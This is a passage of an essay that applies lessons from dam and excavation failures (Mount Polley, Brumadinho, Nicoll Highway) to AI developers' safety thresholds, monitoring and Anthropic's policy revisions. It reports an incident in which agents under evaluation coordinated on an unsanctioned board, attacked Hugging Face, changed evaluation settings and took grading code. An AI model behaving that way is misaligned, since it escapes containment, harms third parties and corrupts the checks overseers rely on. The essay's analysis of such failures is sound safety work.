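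### How much to specify in advance

In its first policy, Anthropic named the safeguards for higher capability levels in advance and promised to pause if they were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The current policy calls for a reasoned argument instead, because Anthropic found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future capability levels.

Peck would probably have accepted part of this. His sixth step covers every *foreseeable* significant deviation, so he did not expect engineers to design for conditions nobody could imagine. But Anthropic has foreseen automated research since at least October 2024, when it added a threshold for it. Under Peck's rule, a developer needs a planned course of action for any danger it can foresee, even if the details change later.

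The ASL-3 plan of October 2024 is a useful test of how well such lists age. Its main elements lasted well, and classifiers and access controls are still central to the safeguards that Anthropic promises to maintain in 2026. The details lasted less well. For example, the plan had Claude 3 Haiku scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models have since overtaken both. A binding list that named those two models would have been too rigid, but one that named only the four layers would probably have caused little trouble. This is one case, with only seven months between the plan and its use, and safeguards against misaligned models may be much harder to predict.

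A developer can specify what a safeguard must achieve before anyone has invented it. Similarly, an engineer could require a support that carries 400 kilonewtons and takes one day to install, and let the contractor choose the type. Anthropic partly does this in its recommendations to the industry. For the most serious thresholds, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, but it does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

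A developer can also prepare by giving the missing safeguard a deadline and a test. Anthropic's goal for finding jailbreaks had a deadline of 1 January 2027 and a standard to beat. Anthropic admitted at the outset that it was only moderately confident of success, because this was a research problem. If it had missed the date, everyone would have known that the safeguard was not ready. A developer that cannot yet build a safeguard can at least use a deadline and a test to find out early that it will be late, and plan something else to cover the gap.

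### Whether delay counts

Delay is the obvious way to cover a gap. A developer can start it immediately, without inventing anything or stockpiling materials. OpenAI's only response to a critical capability is delay.

Delay can be a proper contingency measure in engineering. At the Irlam rail bridge in England, a new embankment on soft clay threatened to overload the bridge's foundations. The engineers built waiting periods into the work and adjusted them based on the monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues say this readily reduced the risk. Waiting helps because the embankment's weight slowly squeezes water out of the clay, which makes the clay stronger.

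A stored AI model does not become safer with time, so a delay can reduce the risk only through the work people do during it. A delay is therefore a prepared response only if the developer has decided what that work is, who will do it and what result will end the wait.

Anthropic provided an example in November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

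Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Neither Lotz nor Nolan reports a measurable standard for "satisfied", so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the delay ended because the work was finished or because the company wanted to move on.

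Six weeks is also short relative to the pace of AI progress. At the October 2026 doubling time of 129 days, time horizons grow by about 25 percent in six weeks. Amodei nonetheless called the delay very substantial, in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

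The same concern shapes the policy, which no longer promises a pause regardless of what rivals do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In a close race against less careful rivals, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not chosen a course of action for them in advance.

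Anthropic is also trying out a short delay that does not depend on judging whether a model is dangerous. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving its successors. Amodei has proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. A fixed wait is easy to check and gives evaluators time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. If they find a problem on day 13, though, Anthropic will still need to have a safeguard ready to install or decide to wait longer.

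## Failures that monitoring cannot catch in time

Props stacked on site are useful only if the wall moves before it fails. Some structures hardly move until they collapse, so a crew monitoring one may never see a reading high enough to require the props.

### Ductile and brittle failure

An overloaded steel bar stretches and bends but keeps carrying most of the load, while a stick of chalk snaps. Engineers call the steel ductile and the chalk brittle. Soil can be either. After reaching its peak strength, a ductile soil keeps most of that strength as it deforms, while a brittle soil loses much of it after a small movement.

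Brittle parts are especially dangerous when several share a load. Suppose ten props together hold back 920 tonnes, or 92 tonnes each. Nine can carry up to 100 tonnes, but one is faulty and can carry only 90. If the props are ductile, the faulty one squashes a little and goes on carrying 90 tonnes, and the other nine carry about 92 each. If the props are brittle, the faulty one snaps and carries nothing. The other nine must then carry about 102 tonnes each, so they snap too. Until the first prop broke, a gauge on any of the sound props would have shown a load below 100 tonnes. The struts in the Nicoll Highway excavation had brittle connections, which made that collapse harder to stop.

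Failure can also spread within a single layer of soil. The most heavily loaded spot fails first and weakens, so the soil around it has to carry more of the load. Engineers call this progressive failure, and Peck warned in his 1969 lecture that it could make the observational method seriously uncertain. The first bad reading may come too late for engineers to act on it.

O'Brien and colleagues want engineers to work out how a structure could collapse, where its load would go and how quickly, before deciding to rely on monitoring. Instruments can't replace this analysis because a brittle part may not deform noticeably before it breaks. Engineers have to find such parts by calculation or from the drawings.

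### Three projects in London

O'Brien and colleagues give three examples of projects where engineers could not use the observational method safely. One is the tunnels at Heathrow's Terminal 5, which were lined with rings of unbolted concrete segments. Pressure from the surrounding ground holds such a ring together, much as weight holds the stones of an arch in place. If nearby work relieves too much of that pressure, the lining can collapse suddenly. To use the method, the engineers would have had to measure the total force squeezing each ring, which they could not do reliably. They removed the danger with local works instead, and used the method for most of the terminal's basement.

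At Limehouse Basin, the steel sheets of the wall could have bent until they failed. The design assumed the most probable ground conditions, so it had little safety margin. There was too little time for a contingency measure.

The third example is the Heathrow car park whose columns cracked after the ground moved only 5 to 10 millimetres. It had no ground beams tying its separate foundations together, and the cracks formed quickly. O'Brien and colleagues call it a far outlier among buildings.

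The engineers recognised the tunnel's weakness from its structural details and the Limehouse wall's weakness from a trial, but nobody anticipated the weakness in the car park. More accurate instruments would not have helped at the car park, because an engineer who expected an ordinary building would have considered a reading of 5 millimetres harmless.

### Mount Polley, 2014

Early on 4 August 2014, part of the tailings dam at the Mount Polley mine in British Columbia gave way without warning. An independent panel of engineering experts investigated, and its *Report on Mount Polley Tailings Storage Facility Breach* (2015) traces the failure to a layer of silt and clay 8 to 10 metres below the original ground surface.

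Loads in the geological past had compressed this clay layer, so it was fairly stiff when construction began. As the company raised the dam, the clay came under more weight than it had ever carried and began to behave differently. When clay in this state shears quickly, its grains tend to pack closer together, but the water between them cannot escape in time. The water pressure rises, the grains press on each other less firmly and the clay loses strength.

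The designers had not recognised that this could happen. They assumed the clay and silt under the dam were stiff everywhere. They relied on only four boreholes deeper than 8 metres, none of them where the dam broke.

This error greatly affected the factor of safety, which is the dam's available strength divided by the strength it needs to stay standing. The design required at least 1.3. In 2013, the designers calculated 1.58 for the instrumented section of the embankment nearest the breach, and the company went on raising the dam. The panel later recalculated the factor at the breach using the clay's real behaviour and got about 1.05 for the end of that year.

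Engineers had set trigger values for water pressure under the main embankment, but not under the one that failed. They thought triggers were unnecessary there because they considered its calculated factors of safety "sufficiently high", but the calculation had overlooked the weak clay.

The nearest reliable inclinometer was about 300 metres from the breach and beyond the foot of the dam. Crews could not install instruments under the slope because it was too steep to reach. Even a piezometer in the right area would probably have missed the sudden rise in pressure, because it happens along the surface where the soil slides, and nobody can know beforehand exactly where that surface will be.

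Elsewhere on the same dam, monitoring had worked. In 2009 an inclinometer detected movement under the main embankment, and a larger buttress, a bank of rock against the foot of the slope, stopped it. In 2012 the provincial regulator questioned that embankment's low factor of safety but accepted the smaller margin, citing the piezometer triggers as sufficient mitigation.

The panel concluded that failing to recognise the critical failure mode had "reduced the Observational Method to mere trial and error". The company raised the dam, saw nothing alarming and raised it again. The mine had trouble finding enough rock for buttresses even in normal times, and could not have built one during a rapid failure.

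A new team of designers had just reached a similar conclusion. Their plan for the next raise, dated 25 July 2014, cited Peck's requirement for actions prepared in advance, but acknowledged that brittle soil would lose strength too fast for anyone to notice and respond. They therefore proposed a buttress, to be built in late 2014 or early 2015 whatever the instruments showed. The panel calculated that the buttress would have raised the factor of safety to about 1.2 and saved the dam, even though its designers had not allowed for the actual clay layer.

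### Brumadinho, 2019

The tailings dam at Brumadinho was 86 metres high and had stopped receiving tailings in 2016. When it collapsed on 25 January 2019, the slope failed completely in less than ten seconds, and about three quarters of the stored tailings flowed out within five minutes. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) found that no monitoring device had detected a precursor.

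| What watched the dam | What it showed | Why it gave no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 survey markers on the crest | No clear trend | Surveyors measured them about once a month, and could not detect such small movements |
| Six working inclinometers | No significant movement | Only two had a usable record, with readings about every two months |
| Radar scanning the face every three minutes | Mostly noise, with false movements of up to 700 mm a month | Damp vegetation and humid air disturbed the signal |
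| Piezometers | Water levels steady or slowly falling | The collapse did not need a rise in water level |
| Drone video seven days earlier | No signs of distress | The dam had not visibly cracked or bulged |

Satellite images that the panel analysed afterwards showed parts of the dam face moving by up to 36 millimetres a year. The radar's maker quoted a precision of 3 millimetres a month, which is also 36 millimetres a year, so the movement would have been hard to detect by radar even in good conditions.

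The dam moved so little because the tailings were rich in iron, and iron oxides had probably bonded the grains together. This made the material stiff but brittle. Apart from this bonding, the tailings were loose and full of water. When the bonds broke, the grains packed closer together, the water pressure rose sharply and the solid dam turned into a heavy liquid, a process engineers call liquefaction. Robertson and colleagues concluded that slow internal creep, together with a small loss of strength after heavy rain, was enough to start it.

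A nearby seismograph did record faint vibrations, probably from the first loss of strength inside the dam. They began about 28 seconds before any movement was visible, which was too little time to evacuate the mine's canteen and offices in the path of the mud.

Others dispute the finding that there was no useful warning. Grebby, Sowter and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced analysis of satellite data reveals ground deformation precursors*, processed satellite radar data with a different technique. They found movements that ordinary settlement could not explain, and argued that the timing of the collapse was foreseeable. According to the University of Nottingham's *Brazilian dam collapse could have been predicted with latest satellite radar imaging*, routine use of the technique could have predicted the collapse date to within a week, about 40 days ahead. Petley (2021) took the result as evidence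 that even dams that fail very rapidly probably show detectable signs of distress first.

Both sides have weaknesses. The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* (2020) reports that Vale, the mine's owner, commissioned the expert panel, and that Brazil's mining regulator had accused the company of withholding information that could have prevented the disaster. Grebby and colleagues, however, made their forecast knowing when the dam had collapsed, and a forecast for one dam does not show how often the technique would raise false alarms at dams that stay up. The satellite evidence is a good reason to monitor dams this way, and 40 days would have been ample time to move the canteen, but it is not a good reason to leave people below a brittle dam and rely on the forecast.

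### What to do when warning is unreliable

Mount Polley and Brumadinho needed different remedies. At Mount Polley, the engineers had not recognised how the dam could fail, so they measured the wrong things in the wrong places. More instruments of the same kind would have produced additional reassuring readings. The engineers needed to search better for failure modes. The panel recommended that companies submit a detailed evaluation of all failure modes, keep it up to date, and make more use of independent review boards.

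At Brumadinho, design documents had raised the possibility of liquefaction in the 1990s, more than 20 years before the collapse. Later calculations gave lower factors of safety than the designers required. When engineers know a structure could fail suddenly, they need a design whose safety doesn't depend on a warning. That could mean a flatter slope, good drainage from the start, or keeping people out of the way.

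Adding such protection late can itself be dangerous. In 2018, crews at Brumadinho began drilling long drains into the dam to lower the water inside. While they were installing the fifteenth, mud flowed out of the hole and water pressure rose nearby. Vale stopped the work, which left the dam with fewer drains than planned. Robertson and colleagues concluded that the incident did not contribute to the collapse.

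The Mount Polley panel went further and recommended removing most of the water from tailings before storing them. Dry, compacted tailings would mostly stay in place even if the structure around them failed. The panel admitted that this costs more to build and run, but argued that the usual comparisons leave out the cost of failures.

### AI harms that leave no time to respond

Losing control of a model's weights is the clearest AI counterpart to a brittle failure. Developers who publish weights choose when to release them and can test the model first, but they do not choose when a thief takes them. An alarm after the weights have been copied may help to identify the thief, but it does not get the weights back. Security therefore has to be in place before the model is worth stealing, as the Mount Polley buttress had to be in place before the clay weakened.

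A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights must also consider abilities that its tests missed. If users later find a better way to prompt the model, the developer can add a safeguard to a hosted model but not to a published one. The most pessimistic forecast is therefore a better basis for this decision than the most likely one. Still, losing the weights does not make a catastrophe certain, because an attacker has to do the laboratory work and others may notice.

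Harm can also occur before a developer has decided whether a model crosses a threshold. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

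OpenAI reported, in an account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Engineers monitoring a wall do not face this problem, because a wall cannot adjust the gauge that measures it. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it.

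This incident calls for both remedies from the dams. The isolation did not stop the agents from working together, so anyone planning such a test now has to treat cooperation as a possible failure mode. The test itself caused the harm, so a commitment to add safeguards after a bad result would have come too late. Testers do not yet know how capable the model is, so they need to contain it as if it had the greatest ability they think plausible.

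Monitoring is still useful during a test because a developer can shut down its agents much faster than a mine operator can build a buttress, provided someone is watching and has the authority to act. Shutting them down limits the damage but does not undo what they have already done to another company's systems.

The same problem affects models that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. This gives evaluators some time, but they run the model during the wait, so the wait protects against hasty use only if the tests are well contained.

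### Do abilities arrive abruptly?

A sudden gain in ability could also take a model past a threshold before the developer has prepared. Broad measurements are mostly evidence against such jumps. The time horizons METR measures have grown fairly steadily across many models, and the recent faster growth looks more like a steeper trend than a single jump.

Individual models can still appear to jump, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with its estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Its predecessor's was five hours, and a doubling time of 129 days would have raised that to only about 7.5 hours. However, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that the model may have been on the trend. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is better evidence that the pace can change, but it describes progress over many months.

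Steady improvement at individual steps can also produce a sudden change in which projects a model can complete. Suppose a dangerous project has 20 steps, the model is equally reliable at each, and failing any one ruins the project.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer that tests only the whole project would see almost no success at first and then a rapid rise, while testing each step would show the ability developing earlier. Real projects follow this pattern less closely, because people can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. If one step blocks the rest, a model that learns to do it could make the whole project possible at once, while the average score across all the steps would hardly change.

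The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours steady growth in general ability, but it does not rule out an abrupt gain in a particular dangerous ability. Developers have too few measurements of most dangerous abilities to draw a trend. An engineer who could not rule out brittle clay under a dam would build the buttress first. Taking precautions in advance against every imaginable AI danger would be very expensive, so developers have to choose. The strongest candidates are harms that are both severe and irreversible, such as the biological attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI already guard against.

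## The Nicoll Highway collapse, where an alarm level was relaxed twice

A railway excavation beside the Nicoll Highway in Singapore collapsed on 20 April 2004, killing Heng Yeow Pheow, Liu Rong Quan, Tan Lock Yong and Vadivil s/o Nadeson. Unlike at Brumadinho, where the instruments showed almost nothing before the dam collapsed, the instruments here had recorded trouble for weeks, and the builders had explained it away.

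The government appointed a Committee of Inquiry, with a judge and two engineering assessors, which heard 172 witnesses of fact and 19 experts. Its findings make this a rare case in which outsiders can follow how a team convinced itself to continue despite its own alarm.

### Thirty metres down in soft clay

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) had hired a joint venture of Nishimatsu and Lum Chang to design and build a section of tunnel for its new Circle Line. The crew was digging a trench, where it would build the tunnel and then cover it over. *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) describes the site as reclaimed land, with a few metres of sand over about 30 metres of soft clay. Contractors had dug in such ground for Singapore's underground railway since the early 1980s, but only to about 18 to 20 metres. This trench was to be 33 metres deep, which the Committee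 of Inquiry's *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004) calls the deepest excavation in marine clay in Singapore.

Two concrete walls about 20 metres apart held back the clay, and steel struts braced the walls against each other. Most struts pushed against a waler, a horizontal steel beam that spreads the force along the wall. Before digging began, a subcontractor had injected cement into the clay to form two hard slabs, which acted as buried struts. The crew had to break out the upper slab as they dug down. By 20 April, the crew had installed nine levels of struts and dug to a depth of about 30 metres.

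### Two design errors

The designers calculated the forces on the walls with PLAXIS, a program new to LTA's projects. Engineers could enter the strength of clay directly (Method B) or have the program calculate it from other properties (Method A). The manual recommended Method A, but that method overestimates the strength of soft clay that cannot drain. Endicott puts the overestimate at about 18 percent. Richard Davies, who investigated the collapse for LTA, put it at about 50 percent in a talk reported by the magazine Tunnels & Tunnelling. Both say the error roughly halved the predicted bending in the walls, and Endicott says it also roughly halved the predicted movement.

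The second error was that the designers overestimated how much load the connections between the struts and the walers could carry. The connections had about half the strength they needed. The crew had also left out some splays, the angled pieces that spread a strut's force along the waler. By Davies's account, leaving them out increased the load on the connection by about 30 percent.

At the deeper levels, the team had switched from plates to pieces of steel channel to stiffen the connection. Endicott describes this as a strengthening measure, adopted after walers buckled at a nearby part of the site in February 2004. According to Davies, later analysis and physical tests showed that the new connection was about as strong as the old one but more brittle. The Committee thought the failure would probably have been slower and confined to a small area if plates had been used throughout.

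The two errors made each other worse. Davies said that a conventional design using the right clay strength would have had thicker, deeper walls and much stronger struts at the eighth level. It could then have tolerated the loss of a connection at the ninth.

### An objection answered with early readings

About three months before the collapse, a university professor reviewing two other parts of the project pointed out that the designers should have used Method B. The designers replied that wall movements measured nearby supported Method A.

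Those movements came from early stages of digging, when the two methods predict nearly the same movement, so they could not settle the question. Endicott calculates that Method A understates the force on the wall by only about 4 percent at any one stage, but the effect accumulates as the dig goes deeper. The professor and LTA's senior technical staff warned that the problem was severe, but senior managers took no action.

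### How the team moved the limit

The part of the trench that collapsed had an inclinometer on each side to measure how far the walls moved inwards. The project had three trigger levels for this movement, called alert, action and alarm. When the wall passed the alarm level, the team did a back-analysis, which gave a larger predicted movement, and relaxed the level. The wall passed the relaxed level too, and the team did another back-analysis and relaxed the level again.

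In each back-analysis, the team reduced the strength of the soil in its model until the model's largest wall movement matched the measured one. Weaker soil pushes harder on the wall, so the model wall moved further. But a wall also moves further if its struts are giving way. An engineer can tell which explanation is right from the force in the struts, but not from the wall's movement alone.

| | If the soil is pushing harder | If the struts are giving way | What the instruments recorded |
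|---|---|---|---|
| Wall movement | Increases | Increases | Increased |
| Force in the struts | Increases | Levels off or falls | Levelled off, then fell |

Endicott illustrates this with a strut at the seventh level. A sound strut behaves like a stiff spring, so the force in it should increase as the walls move closer together. The walls kept moving closer, but the force barely changed in late March and fell during April. A back-analysis that also had to match the strut forces would have shown that the struts were no longer sound.

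The model also failed to match the shape of the wall. Suppose a wall bulges inwards by 200 millimetres. If the bulge is a smooth curve over a height of 30 metres, its radius is about 560 metres, but if it is confined to 10 metres of height, the radius is about 60 metres and the concrete bends much more sharply. Endicott estimates that this wall would not spring back if it bent more tightly than a radius of about 200 metres. The largest movement is the same in both cases, so a team that matches only that number cannot tell a sound wall from a damaged one. The inclinometers showed that the wall had bent past the limit at one point weeks before the collapse, but nobody recognised this when relaxing the alarm level.

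The alarm level was also a poor measure of the wall's safety from the start. Endicott explains that a limit on total movement is suitable for protecting the surrounding ground and nearby property, but the wall itself needed a limit on its curvature. This may have made the relaxations easier to accept. A team that thinks the limit protects nearby property can reasonably raise it if that property is unharmed, without considering what the extra movement means for the wall.

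Davies told the meeting that the back-analysis had "not been a proper process", because the engineers only tweaked parameters and had no satisfactory model to start from. *Re-Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model* describes a later calculation that gave reasonable estimates of both the wall movements and the strut loads. It used high-quality soil tests that became available only after the inquiry, so the site team could not have produced the same model. Even without those tests, the team could have noticed that its own model predicted rising forces in struts where the measured forces were falling.

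### Why the strut alarms stayed silent

Instruments measured the force in the struts every hour, and these readings had their own alarms, but none went off. The table shows why, using a hypothetical strut designed to carry at most 1,000 tonnes. The percentages are Endicott's figures for the instrumented strut at the ninth level, except the second, which combines two of those figures (20 percent of a 75 percent preload).

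| Measurement or limit | Share of design load | On a 1,000-tonne strut |
|---|---|---|
| Force the crew was to jack into the strut at installation (the preload) | 75% | 750 tonnes |
| Force left within an hour | 15% | 150 tonnes |
| Highest reading before the collapse | 35% | 350 tonnes |
| Lowest warning level | 50% | 500 tonnes |

The designers had set alarms for struts carrying too much load but not for struts carrying too little, even though a strut that isn't pushing on the wall isn't supporting it. As the connections gave way, the readings stayed within the alarm system's safe range. Endicott calculates that, just before the collapse, the nine levels of struts together provided 67 percent of the intended force, so the wall was "barely supported".

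A lower limit on strut load would have given plenty of warning. If the team had decided to investigate any strut that lost more than half its preload, the ninth-level strut would have set off the alarm within an hour. Struts at the eighth level had lost their preload in a similar way one month before the collapse, and struts at the seventh level two months before.

These figures come from poor instruments. The Committee found that a specialist subcontractor had supplied erroneous strut readings and that LTA and the main contractor had relied on them extensively. Endicott adds that nobody properly corrected the data when strain gauges malfunctioned. The experts on both sides accepted the trends in the readings but not their size, so the true load at the ninth level may have been well above or below 35 percent. A lower limit would still have been useful, because if a strut appears to lose four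 fifths of its preload in an hour, either the strut or the gauge has a serious fault and should be inspected.

The low readings also made other evidence less convincing. When an engineer at the meeting said that people did not seem to believe the wall movements, Davies replied that large movements had occurred only there and that the strut loads had not exceeded their design values.

### The last day

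On the evening of 17 April, the crew began breaking out the upper slab of hardened clay, removing one of the wall's supports. At about 8 a.m. on 20 April, site staff saw walers buckling at the ninth level. The site engineer checked the computerised monitoring and was reassured that the strut forces there were below the alarm levels.

Workers started pouring concrete into the buckled beams to stiffen them. Between 9:00 and 9:15, a ninth-level strut failed at its connection, about 12 metres from the instrumented one. The damage got worse during the morning, so the workers gave up on the ninth level and tried to strengthen the eighth. The struts made loud metallic sounds over six hours. At 1:00 in the afternoon, the inclinometer on the south side showed more than 400 millimetres of movement.

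According to Davies, the eighth-level connections were about 50 percent stronger than those at the ninth, and carried the extra load until about three o'clock. Then an eighth-level waler buckled and the order to evacuate came. At about half past three, the walls fell towards each other. The highway alongside sank by as much as 13 metres, but the traffic had time to stop. Rescuers recovered three bodies, but Heng Yeow Pheow's remained buried at the site.

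David Hight, the contractor's expert, disputed that the design errors had made the collapse inevitable. He argued that the ninth-level connections yielded when the excavation passed below them, but the strut loads then stayed steady, so something else must have started the collapse. He suggested that the posts supporting the struts moved up or down relative to the walls, forcing the connections sideways. Hight was presenting his client's case, but he did explain why the loads stayed steady and the final collapse was so fast.

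Both accounts depend on a connection that had already yielded and was brittle, so continuing was unsafe even if Hight's is correct. Hight's account suggests that the strut readings could not have given a useful last-minute warning, even with better alarms. The team had its best chance to act weeks earlier, when the struts lost their preload and the wall passed its first alarm level.

### What the Committee concluded

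The Committee blamed the builder and wrote that the collapse "could have been prevented", according to the Singapore government's press release, *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005). There had been warnings from an early stage, but people had not taken them seriously. Nobody took daily inclinometer readings at key locations during critical periods, and the interpretation of the data was "perfunctory".

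The Committee was especially critical of the two back-analyses. The team's second back-analysis was flawed, but all the experts agreed that even its results meant work should not have continued in that area. The Committee warned that back-analysis is safe only if engineers do it properly, honestly and in good faith. It called the method "a treacherous contrivance" once it "degenerates into a curve fitting exercise" to justify carrying on.

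All back-analysis involves some curve fitting. The trouble comes when the team has already decided to continue and needs a model that permits it.

The team was under pressure to continue. According to Endicott, it was trying to finish two months' work in one so that it could hand the site over to the track-laying contractor on schedule. The Committee recommended balancing such production pressures with precautions.

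The Committee called the absence of a stop-work order a critical safety failure and insisted that ordering a halt in unsafe conditions must be a "realistic option" on any site. The authorities issued a stop-work order to the joint venture only after the collapse.

### Prosecutions and aftermath

The Committee recommended that the public prosecutor look into possible offences by one company and four people.

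| Party | Main allegation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nishimatsu | Failing to provide a sound retaining wall and a safe site | S$200,000 fine for each of two offences |
| Nishimatsu's project director | Neglect that contributed to the unsafe site | S$200,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Nishimatsu's project coordinator | Neglect over both the wall and the site, or alternatively causing the deaths by negligence | As for the project director, or up to 24 months in prison on the alternative charge |
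| Nishimatsu's design manager | Neglect over both the wall and the site, or alternatively causing the deaths by a rash act | As for the project coordinator |
| The LTA official legally responsible for supervising the works | Breach of the conditions of the building permit | S$10,000 fine or 6 months in prison |

The Committee also recommended warnings for six other people and two subcontracting companies, and counselling for three people. One of the three was the most senior LTA officer with overall control of the project. The Committee held him primarily accountable for the failure to stop work, but found no evidence that he had committed a criminal offence. The people who could have stopped the works were therefore penalised much less than those who had designed and built them.

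Prosecutors later charged Nishimatsu and all four people, Tunnels & Tunnelling reported. Nishimatsu pleaded guilty to failing to ensure that the site was of sound construction and properly maintained, and admitted that it was largely responsible for the design errors. When it reported the plea, the magazine wrote that the three executives were still awaiting the outcome of their cases.

LTA abandoned the partly built station and tunnels and relocated the station. The National Library Board records that the authorities expected the Circle Line to open about a year late. Singapore also tightened its rules on temporary works and monitoring. But Endicott reports that a similar 30-metre excavation collapsed in another city in September 2007. The connections between its struts and walers had the same basic weakness, though too little evidence survived to establish the cause.

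### A conventional design with monitoring

Neither the Committee's published summary nor Endicott describes the project as using the observational method or mentions a second design prepared for worse conditions. The designers calculated what walls and struts were needed, and the monitoring was meant to check the result. The Committee found the contingency measures inadequate. By the standards of Peck and Eurocode 7, this was a conventional design with monitoring.

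The observational method's rules would have excluded this excavation because its brittle connections could fail suddenly. The collapse is therefore not evidence that the method fails when engineers follow it.

How to interpret a high reading also depends on the type of design. Readings often exceed a most probable forecast, but a conventional design should be cautious enough that most walls move less than predicted. Duncan Nicholson of the consultancy Arup pointed out at the meeting that readings from about 70 percent of the 31 inclinometers along 1.5 kilometres of excavation had exceeded the predicted values. Because so many forecasts were wrong in the same direction, the most likely explanation was a mistake common to all of them, and Method A was an obvious candidate.

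Once the team began using measurements to justify new limits, it was in practice designing by observation. It revised its forecast, as that method allows, but had not prepared a response in case the revised forecast was also wrong.

### Errors to look for elsewhere

Several of the errors at Nicoll Highway can occur wherever people rely on measurements and limits. They can often be spotted before anything fails.

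- An alarm has only one side. The way to find out is to ask what the instrument would read if the part it measures stopped working. If the answer is a low number and the alarm responds only to high ones, silence proves nothing.
- People raise a limit after a reading has passed it. This can be legitimate if they have learned something new. It is suspicious if they cannot name a result that would have made them keep the old limit and stop.
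- A revised model matches the one measurement that caused the alarm, and nobody has checked it against the others. The best check is a measurement that the engineers did not use when adjusting the model.
- Someone uses a limit chosen to protect one thing as evidence that another is safe.
- Early results settle an argument about later stages, although both sides would have predicted much the same early results.
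- A reassuring number outweighs damage that people can see. Buckled steel was direct evidence of failure, while the strut readings were an indirect measure from a few points.
- A team treats a repair as proof that it has solved the problem, without testing whether the repaired part is strong enough or how it would fail.

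## How AI developers have revised their thresholds

Engineers who use the observational method expect to revise their limits as they learn about the ground. The relaxed alarm level in Singapore was dangerous because of how the team arrived at it, and changes to AI thresholds should also be judged by how developers arrive at them. Anthropic's record is the easiest to check because the company keeps its old policies online and publishes a changelog with its reasons for revising them.

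### The autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic was automatically required to apply stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the threshold to a "checkpoint". If a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and prepares stronger safeguards faster, but does not have to apply them.

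Anthropic explains in the changelog that the original threshold was partly a stopgap while it worked to understand the threats better. It had come to believe that a model with these abilities at the level it first considered would not need ASL-3 safeguards.

The changelog doesn't give the distance between the models of the time and the threshold, but it can be roughly estimated. Anthropic's benchmark was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in late 2025. Working back 13 months at METR's doubling time of 129 days gives about half an hour for October 2024. METR's tasks differ from Anthropic's, but a gap this wide suggests that no model was about to cross the threshold. By the time models could do two-to-eight-hour tasks, Anthropic was already using ASL-3 safeguards because of the risk from biological weapons, so the change probably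 reduced protection very little.

At the same time, Anthropic admitted on its policy page that it had fallen short of its own rules in four ways:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without first updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests.
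- It did not design the tests in one domain to establish the promised sixfold buffer.

The company judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policies more flexible. Better tracking is an obvious remedy, but more flexibility is harder to accept, because a company that loosens a requirement after missing it has to show that the requirement was wrong as well as inconvenient.

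### Two changes just before ASL-3

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, and the same update added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. But the new promise is weaker than the old one, which required Anthropic to plan one level ahead, much as Peck's sixth step does.

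The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the release, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. On its policy page, Anthropic calls this a minor revision to a footnote. In addition to its argument about jailbreaks, it said that few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

That argument is incomplete because Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and a single thief could give everyone that access by publishing the weights online. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but doesn't reduce its consequences.

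In a different part of the policy, Anthropic now recommends that developers who reach its automated-research threshold guard against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. This is consistent with its earlier position, because the recommendation applies to far more capable models. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. The company has since determined that it has met the threshold.

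### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

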